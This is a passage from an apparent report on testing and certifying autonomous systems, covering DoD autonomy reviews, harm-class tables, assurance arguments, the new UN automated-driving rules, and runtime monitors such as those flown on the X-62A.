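Weapons can face further checks under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is meant to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This definition depends on what the weapon may do, so a simple weapon can qualify even though a very complex surveillance drone may not.

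These weapons must normally pass two senior reviews. In the first, before formal development, officials check that the test plans are strict enough for the consequences of an unintended attack. In the second, before fielding, they check that testing has shown the weapon to work under realistic conditions. Some later changes can also trigger a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including certain ones that defend a base against sudden attack while an operator supervises them. The directive thus ties the standard of evidence to possible harm, but it has no table for converting harm into a number of tests.

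It is hard to tell how much these reviews have changed test plans. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In August 2023 an official said that the review process had started but gave no details, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

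The directive may also change soon, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gives the Pentagon 90 days to update it. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing. The definitions matter as much as the rules on testing, because a narrower definition would exempt some weapons from review altogether. Just Security's July analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them.

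The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 13 August, the Department of War's *DoW Directives* still listed the January 2023 text with no changes. Anyone planning tests for an autonomous weapon should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 reviews.

### Problems with harm classes for learned software

Harm tables work best for software that people write line by line. In MIL-STD-882, index 1 requires the same tasks as index 2, plus an analysis of the code. In a conventional braking program, that analysis might reveal a wrong sign or a missing check. But a learned pedestrian detector's behaviour depends on millions of values learned from data. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and looks the same whether the detector is good or useless. Raising the detector from index 2 to index 1 would therefore add work but little evidence about the component that worries the testers most.

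The tables can also give a team more credit for process than for performance. A team could complete every task at index 1 and still not know how often its detector misses a child in the rain. Measuring that rate very carefully would not reduce the team's index, because the index depends only on severity and control.

Some of the bargaining also moves to an earlier stage. A project team that can't argue about the tests can still argue that two safeguards are independent, or that an accident would injure two people rather than three. These arguments are narrower than one about whether a whole test plan is good enough, but two teams will reach the same class only if they agree on the facts that go into the table.

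The most serious problem is that systems of very different complexity can get the same rating. Suppose one hospital cart has a single obstacle detector, and another has fifty components that share data and plan routes together. Either could kill a patient by failing to deliver blood, so the most critical software in both gets index 1. But the second cart can fail in many more ways, including some in which every component works correctly on its own. SORA has the same weakness. Two drones with the same size, speed and route start with the same ground and air risk classes, even if one follows a fixed path and the other chooses its own.

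Supporters of the tables can reply that a class was meant only as a minimum for the test plan. Engineers assign the MIL-STD-882 index to each software function, so a cart with more safety functions needs more analysis and testing. The Pentagon's rule goes further and covers interactions directly, requiring testers to consider every model and the models' combined outcomes. Tables can also include measured performance, as SORA already does by limiting how much collision risk may remain.

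This reply is persuasive about the number of functions but weaker about coupling, because fifty separate assessments don't show how the components affect one another. The Pentagon's rule requires testers to examine these effects but doesn't specify how many combinations to try. A planner can reasonably use harm to decide how strong the evidence must be, and complexity to decide which tests could provide it. The two carts would then need equally strong evidence, but from different tests.

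Aviation bodies are trying to fix the mismatch with learned software by keeping harm classes and changing the work each one requires. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scheme in which developers define the operating conditions in detail, show that their data cover those conditions, and control how the model learns. They then test the trained model on separate data and check it again on the hardware that will run it. How many objectives they must meet, and how strictly, depends on the consequences of a failure and on how much authority the software has. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment.

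SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, whose standards many aviation authorities accept, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning called ARP6983/ED-324. For the pedestrian detector, rules of this kind would replace a largely pointless study of the code with checks on the data and the trained model. That is a real improvement, but aviation has too little experience with such software to show that meeting more of these objectives leads to fewer accidents. The drafts also cover only models that engineers train by supervised learning and freeze before use, so they leave out much the same systems as the Pentagon's manual, including drones that learn by trial and error and agents built on language models.

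## The case for writing the assurance argument first and choosing tests from it

A harm class determines how strong the evidence must be, but not which tests could supply it. Many safety engineers choose the tests by working backwards from the decision the results must support. They write the assurance argument before the test plan and include a test only if a claim in the argument depends on it.

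The Department of Defense recommends assurance arguments as a way to organise test data and other evidence. But a team that writes its argument after testing may find that it has millions of simulated miles to support one claim but no evidence for another. If it writes the argument first, it can find the gap while there is still money and track time to fill it.

Porter and colleagues break ordinary test design into four steps. Testers identify the system's tasks, the outcomes they can measure, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points from which they can infer performance across those conditions. Writing the assurance argument first gives testers a reason for testing one task or outcome and leaving out another.

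### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the cart stops before it hits anyone". The context is the use and the operating conditions for which the team makes the claim. A strategy explains why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Evidence is a test result, proof or record that directly supports a claim. An assumption is something the team relies on without having shown it. Engineers usually draw these parts as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

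The hospital cart that carries blood needs only a small tree. Its top claim could be that the cart can take blood from the blood bank to the operating theatres without unacceptable risk to patients, staff or visitors. The context is a single level corridor with the lights always on, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and theatres that can wait ten minutes for blood if the cart breaks down. The strategy is to split the claim by the two ways the cart could hurt someone, by hitting them or by delivering blood late. The first three claims below deal with collisions and the last two with delay.

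| Claim | Finding that would defeat it | Cheapest test that could produce the finding | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector reports anyone within 3 metres ahead | It misses a patient in a wheelchair or on the floor | A large batch of corridor images | The images resemble what the cart's own camera sees |
| 2. The software orders a stop after every such report | One sequence of inputs that produces no order | A proof about the stopping logic | The program on the cart matches the logic in the proof |
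| 3. The loaded cart stops within 1.5 metres of the report | A longer stop on a wet floor | Braking trials in the corridor | The brakes stay as good as they were in the trials |
| 4. The cart alerts a porter within one minute of stalling | A silent stall | Bench tests with a cut cable or a jammed wheel | The hospital's wireless network is working |
| 5. A porter delivers the blood within eight minutes of the alert | A slower delivery at night | Unannounced drills at 3 a.m. | The hospital keeps the same number of night porters |

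An assurance argument can be wrong even when all its evidence is sound, because its strategy may be flawed. If a visitor steps out of a doorway one metre ahead of the cart, the cart will hit the visitor even if the detector, software and brakes all perform as claimed. No test of those three claims would reveal the problem. The team needs another claim, perhaps that the cart passes doorways slowly enough to stop within half a metre, and a test of that claim.

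Laying out the tree also shows where meeting one claim makes another harder to meet. A detector that mistakes shadows for people satisfies claim 1, but the cart will keep stopping for nothing, and the porters may get so many alerts that claim 5 fails. The image batch therefore has to include many images of empty corridors.

### Methods for building the argument

The University of York has published two guides with patterns of claims for a team to fill in. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single learned component. Its six stages deal with the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model, and its deployment. For the supply truck's pedestrian detector, a team would start from the truck's 70-metre stopping distance and require the detector to find pedestrians at least that far away. It would then argue that the data include enough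 rain and darkness, check the trained model on data not used in its development, and confirm that the detector still works on the truck's own camera and computer. A pedestrian missed at 60 metres would then be direct evidence against a claim about the truck, whereas an average accuracy score might hide the miss.

SACE, published in 2022, covers the complete system. A team starts with the operating conditions and the hazardous situations that could arise in them, then works through a safe way of operating, the requirements, the design, possible failures and verification. One stage deals with what the system does outside its operating conditions. Planners can easily forget this stage because the top claim excludes those conditions. However, a truck approved for rain but not for snow may still run into snow mid-trip. An AMLAS argument about the detector fits inside the SACE argument about the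 truck.

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It has long lists of topics that a safety case must address and pitfalls that it should avoid, but lets the manufacturer decide how to structure the argument. The lists help expose omissions, though a team could give a shallow answer to every item. The standard sets no pass marks or minimum number of road miles, but it requires an independent assessment and measurements during use that show whether the claims still hold.

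The Department of Defense's guidebook covers assurance cases in only a few pages, in section 5.2.7. It advises teams to develop the argument alongside the system and to break down claims until each is specific enough for concrete evidence. It also advises them to record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and their answers to each. For systems with learned components, the guidebook recommends AMLAS. It warns that a full argument takes a lot of time and can become hard to manage. For the survey robot in an empty mine, a one-page argument might be enough.

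### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have now adopted this approach for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that sets vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement.

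Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". A manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It must describe the operating conditions, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. It must also run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, with regular internal and independent audits.

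The tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote included a duty to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The rules contain no numerical pass marks. One provision states only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle office also said automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

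With so few fixed thresholds, a lot depends on the assessor, who may demand demonstrations or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 under which assessors could use the manufacturer's safety claims to select scenarios for confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs also records SAE International's proposal that these tests should check the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road trials that nobody can repeat exactly. If assessors work this way, a broad claim exposes a manufacturer to more tests, which is a good reason to claim only what it can support.

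The rules themselves have gaps that an argument should expose. In a document of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out requirements with no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement. In the cart's table, these would be a claim with no test and a test with no claim. The European Commission also listed testing whether a safety case is suitable among the matters needing further work.

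The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 treaty, each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the rules, as NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

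Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue convincingly is not specific or objective. NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

### Tailoring a plan without losing the argument

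These methods imply a procedure for fitting a test plan to a particular system and use. For the supply truck, it could run as follows:

1. State the top claim and its operating conditions. The truck can carry supplies between two depots on paved roads, by day or night and in rain but not snow, without endangering anyone.
2. Split the claim. The detector finds pedestrians, the truck brakes in time, the planner avoids closed roads, and soldiers can free the truck when it asks for help.
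3. Ask what finding would defeat each part. For the last one, it might be a soldier who doesn't notice the request or who steers the truck into a ditch.
4. Pick the cheapest tests that could produce those findings. A batch of images can reveal a missed pedestrian, but only a test with people can reveal a missed request for help.
5. Write down the assumptions that join one test to another. A proof that the planner avoids closed roads protects the truck only if its map is correct, so someone has to check the map.
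6. Before dropping a test, name the claim it supported, then either replace the evidence or narrow the claim.

Steps 3 and 4 exclude tests that the system could hardly fail. A hundred laps of an empty track, for example, cannot reveal whether a car fails to detect pedestrians. The finding also determines what testers have to record. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. If the claim is that the car has the right limit, testers need to record the limit the software was using as well as the car's speed.

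A planner can use Step 6 to judge whether a programme's proposal to cut an expensive exercise is reasonable tailoring. Suppose the exercise was the only source of evidence that tired soldiers can free the truck at night. The team could replace it with night drills for a dozen soldiers on the test range. It could also narrow the claim to convoys that carry a trained technician, but the truck would then be less useful and the commander would need to know about the restriction. If neither option is acceptable, the exercise stays in the plan.

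The team also has to update the argument each time it cuts a test. Otherwise it could drop a simulation because the track trials support the same claim, and later drop the track trials because the argument still lists the simulation as support.

In an assurance argument, the intended use sets the top claim, and the possible harm determines how much doubt an official can accept. Complexity adds claims and assumptions further down the tree. The two hospital carts that get the same harm class can also share a top claim, but the one with fifty components needs many more claims about how those components affect one another, and each of those claims needs a test. The argument can therefore account for a difference that the harm tables miss, if the team thinks of the interactions.

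### How evidence adds up

An argument that depends on many claims can be weaker than it looks. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and the team is 90% confident in each, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising confidence in one claim to 99% increases that probability only to 38%, while doing so for all ten increases it to 90%. A planner should therefore spread the test effort over the weak claims instead of concentrating it on one.

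The 35% figure depends on the claims being independent, which is rare because claims often rest on the same assumption. Suppose the team is 92% sure that its simulator is realistic, and all ten claims fail if it isn't. If each claim still has a 90% chance of being true overall, each must have about a 97.8% chance when the simulator is realistic. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.92 × 0.978¹⁰, or about 74%. This is higher than 35% because the claims tend to fail together.

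A shared assumption has the opposite effect on backups. If a truck has two independent safeguards and each has a 90% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that at least one will work. If both depend on the same assumption, and it has a 92% chance of being true, the chance that at least one will work falls to about 92%, so the second safeguard adds very little. If a team knows nothing about how its ten claims are related, the probability that all of them are true could be anything from zero to 90%.

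Few teams could defend the original 90% either. It expresses how sure somebody is that a claim is true, and for a claim such as "the images resemble what the camera sees" there may be no data from which to calculate it. In 2017 the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for quantifying confidence in an argument and showed that such methods can give implausible results. The Department of Defense still lists calculating overall confidence as a difficulty. The arithmetic helps show where an argument is fragile, but an official shouldn't approve a truck just because the calculated confidence is 91%.

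Combining different kinds of evidence is harder still. Scheidt listed this as required research in 2016 and also asked how to use tests of single units in an argument about the whole system. York's guides partly answer the second question, because a component's requirements come from the system's hazards and the component's results are used as evidence in the system's argument.

Fisher and colleagues proposed dividing an autonomous system into three layers, which handle its immediate reactions, its rules and its broader principles, and certifying each layer with methods that suit it. For example, a proof may suit explicit rules, but physical reactions need experiments. Even with evidence for each layer, someone still has to argue that the layers are safe together.

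Several research projects have since combined different kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, used mathematical verification on parts of the software, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced deliberately. Tests on the rig also showed that some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran up against the limits of the real hardware. The engineers needed both simulation and rig results to discover that they had wrongly assumed the simulation results would carry over to the hardware.

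Another project combined formal verification with simulation and other methods to check a robot that hands table legs to a person and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. In a third, engineers drew up a structured argument for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, and supported it by verifying the neural networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar. Each team worked out its own way of combining the evidence, and engineers don't yet have a general method for doing so. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of researchers and engineers, still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

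### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write an assurance argument usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence in its favour and stop looking for hazards. The best-known example is a crewed aircraft, a British Nimrod patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the 2005 safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

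The usual remedy is independent challenge, in which a reviewer with no stake in the project tries to defeat each claim and may ask for tests that the project team would rather not run. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the safety case without checking it properly. Independence is therefore worth little unless reviewers have the time, expertise and authority to reject a claim. The confirmatory tests in the UN rules should give assessors some of that authority by letting them check a claim on a track as well as on paper.

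Recording doubts is another protection. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical software, made this central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building arguments that they proposed in 2020. Each step should ensure that the larger claim is true if the smaller ones are. Authors and reviewers then search for doubts, called defeaters, including reasons the split into smaller claims might be wrong, and record each one and their response. The team should stop only when it can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

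Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a single number can express confidence in an argument. They look separately at how well the evidence and reasoning support the claim, how the team dealt with doubts about it, and what risk the remaining doubts carry. For the hospital cart, a remaining doubt might be that nobody has tested the detector on a child crawling along the floor. An official can understand this doubt and decide whether to accept it, which is harder to do with a score of 87%.

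This approach would probably have made the Nimrod safety case harder to approve without scrutiny, because 40% of its hazards would have appeared as unanswered doubts. It would not have removed the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, and people who are sure of a system tend to stop raising doubts early.

### Faults that no claim anticipates

A team that runs only the tests its claims call for may miss faults that nobody imagined. The Department of Defense also recommends experiments meant to discover how a system behaves rather than to confirm that it meets a specification. In these experiments, testers expose an early version of the system to varied and unusual situations. A strict planner might cut them because they support no particular claim, so the team should add a claim that it has searched hard for unexpected behaviour. It can support that claim with a record of where testers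 looked, for how long, and how often they were still finding something new. If they found a new kind of failure in the last week, the claim is false and the search has to continue.

Some systems are also hard to split into claims about parts. Some self-driving cars use one AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions, so they have no separate detector or planner to test. A team can still split the top claim by situation, with one claim for junctions, another for pedestrians at night and so on. But Porter and colleagues warn that testers cannot infer how a black-box system will behave in scenarios they haven't tested, so each situation needs much more of its own evidence. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group responsible for the new rules consider whether such cars need their own requirements.

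## The case for limiting the system at run time so that tests have less to prove

Limiting what a driving model can do makes it easier to argue that the model is safe, even if it has no separate parts to test. If a small, thoroughly checked monitor can stop a truck from hitting anyone, the claim that the truck is safe around pedestrians depends mainly on the monitor, and nobody has to show that the driving model always makes safe decisions. This approach is called runtime assurance, and it is one of the eleven methods on the Department of Defense's list.

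Supporters of run-time limits point to how much testing a system could need without them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, cite an estimate that using traditional means to show that an autonomous control system is safe could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It let engineers try out new control software while keeping an older, trusted controller available to take over. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of drones in this way, and in 2021 it extended the practice to other aircraft.

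### How a monitor overrides a controller

For the supply truck, runtime assurance could work as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, which here is the driving model, proposes an action, such as continuing at 20 metres per second.
2. The monitor reads the truck's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, preferably from its own sensor.
3. It calculates whether the proposed action would keep the truck inside its safe region, which is the set of situations from which the fallback can still prevent a collision.
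4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it applies the switching rule and hands control to the fallback.
5. The trusted fallback brakes in a straight line until the truck stops. The driving model gets control back only when a stated condition holds, for example that the road ahead is clear.

A vehicle can be outside its safe region before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that has broken no limit, because it is still at the minimum permitted distance from its formation leader, but is closing too fast for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work.

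For the truck, the obstacle must be at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) away when the monitor switches, where *v* is the truck's speed, *t* is the reaction delay and *a* is its braking deceleration. The delay includes the time to take a sensor reading, process it and apply the brakes, plus the longest gap between checks. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of one second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the truck travels 20 metres before it starts to slow and another 50 while braking, for a stopping distance of 70 metres. If the delay is actually 1.5 seconds, the truck needs 80 metres, and with a monitor that switches at 70 it will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

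An aircraft has no such simple formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails that repeatedly simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It calculates a safety margin *H* for the state *x*:

*H*(*x*) = the smaller of *B*(*x* after *T* seconds) and the lowest value of *h*(*x* after *θ* seconds), for *θ* from 0 to *T*

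Here *h* is the distance to a limit, such as the aircraft's height above a permitted floor, and *B* is at least zero if the aircraft has reached a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. If *H* is at least zero, the fallback can bring the aircraft to that condition without breaking a limit on the way. Suppose the floor is 5,000 feet and a diving aircraft is at 7,000. If the lowest point of the simulated pull-up is 5,400 feet, the pilot may continue, but if it is 4,900, the monitor should have started the pull-up earlier.

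Monitors also differ in how they take control. A switching monitor runs a planned manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched monitor keeps control until the system meets stated criteria. A filtering monitor changes the command only as much as safety requires. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, and gives the fallback more weight as the margin shrinks. Mixing is less disruptive than a sudden switch, but testers have to examine the mixtures as well as the two controllers.

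### What testers examine instead

With a monitor on board, testers can move much of their effort to the monitor's logic, its sensors and the fallback. The logic may be short enough to prove correct mathematically. Testers measure how often the sensors miss an obstacle and how long a reading takes to arrive. They test the fallback by braking the fully loaded truck on gravel and on wet roads, because the switching distance is too short if the brakes are weaker than the monitor's calculation allows for.

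Suppose the driving model would cause a collision once in 1,000 hours without the monitor, and the monitor fails to prevent one in 10,000 of those collisions. If these failures are independent, the truck will have a collision about once in 10 million hours, which is too rare to measure by driving. But testers can check the monitor by staging dangerous situations one after another on a test bench or a closed track. They still have to test the driving model, but only enough to estimate how often the monitor will have to act.

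Runtime assurance also reduces the mismatch between learned software and MIL-STD-882, because the code analysis required at index 1 can find faults in a short, human-written monitor. But where someone could die, adding a single monitor would not lower the driving software's index.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, an Air Force handbook by Livermore and Leonard (2020), argues that a monitor also speeds up testing. Once testers have approved a monitor, they can reuse it with any controller that has a compatible interface, so developers can try new software without repeating all the safety tests. Testers can also push the controller until it fails, because the monitor should prevent a crash. Developers can skip the repeated safety tests only if the vehicle stays the same, because a truck with a heavier load or different brakes needs a new switching distance.

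The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook accepts that certification requires weaker evidence about the autonomy itself when a validated runtime assurance manager is on board. Testers then concentrate on showing that the system operates within defined risk tolerances. The guidebook doesn't say how much weaker the evidence may be, so two officials could relax the requirement by very different amounts for the same monitor. Section 5.5.2 also notes that a monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs verification of its own. The department calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

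### Flight tests with fighter aircraft

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a well-established use of this idea, although it supervises a human pilot. According to Singletary and colleagues, flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can disorient pilots or make them pass out. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This response doesn't depend on why the pilot is flying towards a hill, and a monitor for an AI pilot could work the same way. The task suits this approach unusually well, though, because hills don't move and a climb is nearly always safe.

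Engineers can test a monitor before they rely on it. In a 2015 project called Have Raider, the Air Force flew an autonomous wingman with an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system only recorded when it would have acted, while a human safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. This kind of trial can reveal false alarms and late warnings without risking an unnecessary manoeuvre, but it can't show how well the manoeuvre works.

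Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents, including dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a pilot would have had very little time to correct a late mistake.

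The X-62A has safeguards outside the AI agent. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle. If an experiment crosses a boundary, "safety trips" turn off the experimental controller and restore normal F-16 handling, which leaves the safety pilot some margin to recover. The two pilots on board never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). These flights show that a team can change an AI pilot quickly and still fly it safely under close supervision. They are weaker evidence that the safety trips work, because agents that behave well don't test them much.

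Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor, Guardrails, more directly in 14 scenarios over five flights of the X-62A. A human pilot flew the aircraft and in some cases deliberately tried to break the monitor's limits on g-force, altitude and area. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time. Deliberate attempts are much better evidence than hours of ordinary flying, but 14 scenarios are few and no AI agent flew the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes earlier tests of a related monitor on a neural-network pilot, but only in simulation, and the researchers had to tune the monitor's settings before it prevented violations. A neural network might also find combinations of commands that a human pilot wouldn't try, so the flight results may not apply to it.

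In 2026 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying AI agents on F-16s modified under a programme called VENOM. The aircraft first flew in June to check that the modifications worked safely, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. In July a pilot took off, handed control to an agent and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) says the experiments are safe because the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. But this switch relies on human supervision rather than an automatic monitor, so it can act only as fast as the pilot does.

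DARPA's AIR programme will use these aircraft for harder tests. General James Valpiani, then its manager, told Aerospace America that the agents would start with dogfighting and one-against-one engagements at growing distances, then move to two against two and finally four against four. A monitor that enforces a minimum altitude could work much the same way in all these tests, but one that prevents collisions would have to account for seven other aircraft in the largest, some flown by agents whose next move it can't predict.

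### Fences, speed limits and daylight

Restricting the operating conditions is a simpler form of the same idea, because it keeps the system away from danger rather than stepping in when danger is near, as a monitor does. For Have Leash, a proposed flight test of a neural-network wingman, Hobbs and colleagues assume daylight, clear weather and no nearby traffic except a photography aircraft at a safe distance. A fixed altitude band keeps the aircraft clear of the ground. The test team therefore doesn't need to show that the wingman can avoid hills or fly at night.

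A run-time limit could also help the supply truck. If its detector has a range of only 50 metres, the team could limit the truck to 16 metres per second instead of building a better detector. With the same brakes and one-second delay, the truck would stop within 48 metres, but a 100-kilometre trip would take 104 minutes instead of 83.

Restrictions also reduce the number of conditions to test. In the earlier example with ten factors, limiting two of them to two settings each cuts the combinations from 9,765,625 to 1,562,500. Testers can skip the excluded combinations without loss, provided the system never encounters them.

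If a test plan relies on run-time limits, it should also cover how they are enforced. A speed limiter works regardless of what the driver or the software commands, but a rule against driving in snow depends on someone checking the forecast. Since troops often use systems in unplanned ways, a written rule alone is weak protection. If the software enforces a limit using a map or a light sensor, testers should try to defeat the limit, for instance by giving the software a false position.

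The Department of Defense has a related method called task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for limited tasks and add others as it improves. The department compares this to people earning qualifications in stages during training. Officials could certify the truck for daytime runs between two depots before anyone had evidence about night driving. An owner who wants the truck to drive at night will still eventually have to run the tests that the restriction postponed.

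### Hazards a monitor can miss or create

A monitor protects only against hazards that someone has described in advance. It can enforce a minimum distance to other vehicles, but it won't detect that the truck has blocked an ambulance unless its designers thought of that. Livermore and Leonard concede that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurred and hard to draw beforehand. Engineers can reduce the problem by searching for hazards systematically. For each command in the system, Hobbs and colleagues ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. This is more thorough than listing accidents from memory, though the people answering still need to imagine the circumstances.

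Shared sensors are a more practical weakness. If the monitor and the driving model use the same camera, mud on the lens can cause the model to make a mistake and prevent the monitor from detecting it. In the earlier example, the truck would have a collision about once in 10 million hours if the failures were independent. If just 1% of the model's dangerous mistakes come from a fault that also blinds the monitor, it would have one about every 100,000 hours. A separate laser rangefinder would help with the mud, but heavy rain could still affect both sensors. Testers should therefore look for conditions that degrade both sensors together instead of testing each one alone.

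The early X-62A flights left this problem largely unexamined because, according to Valpiani, the agents had "perfect" information and simulated sensors. Lockheed Martin's press release *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent on the X-62A has since used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights. The release doesn't describe how a monitor would cope with a faulty reading.

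Intervention can also cause harm. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless car with a safety system that braked hard if the car left its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Other software limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed, to protect the steering system. In a tight turn towards a concrete barrier, the car couldn't steer fast enough to follow its path, so the safety system slowed it down. The lower speed restricted the steering even more, and the car could get stuck lurching in the middle of an intersection. Each component was simple and reasonable on its own. The cause was a poor choice of settings for the planned paths, so a proof of the braking logic alone would not have found it.

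A gentler intervention or better settings may solve such problems, but a fallback also has to leave the system somewhere safe. Stopping a truck is harmless on an empty track but dangerous on a railway crossing. The team has to test this end state, including how long the system can stay in it and who will come to help.

A monitor also provides no evidence that the system does its job. A supply truck that never leaves the depot would satisfy almost any collision monitor. Officials told Defense News, for example, that the purpose of the X-62A programme was to show they could test AI agents safely in air combat, but they declined to say how often the agents beat the human pilot.

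Supporters can answer that the separation is useful. If a mission failure only wastes time or money, an owner can accept modest evidence that the system works and demand strong evidence only for the monitor. This argument is convincing for a survey robot but fails for the hospital cart, where a stop can itself endanger a patient. The cart's team can use a monitor to support the collision claims, but it still has to test the alert and the porters' response.

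### Where the approach fits

Runtime assurance works best when the system can measure the hazard directly, the fallback can reach a safe state quickly and stay there, and an unfinished mission does little harm. A drone that inspects a fenced site, for example, can measure its position and height, land inside the fence if something goes wrong, and repeat the inspection the next day. Even if its planning software is complicated, the test plan could concentrate on the boundary monitor, the positioning sensors and the landing. The approach also suits early test flights of almost any system, because the test team can choose an empty area and keep a safety pilot on board.

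A run-time monitor is a poor fit when recognising the hazard is as hard as the task itself. A monitor meant to stop an autonomous weapon from attacking civilians would have to tell civilians from soldiers, which would probably require a learned detector much like the weapon's own. The team would then have two components that are hard to test. Simple limits on where and how long the weapon operates could reduce the harm, but testers would still need strong evidence about how it chooses targets within those limits.

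Software agents have both kinds of hazard. An agent that repairs code can work under permissions that stop it from deleting a database or reaching the internet, and testers can attack those permissions directly. No simple monitor can detect a subtle mistake in a repair, so the team has to test the agent's work or have a person review it.

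## The case for fielding early and taking evidence from use

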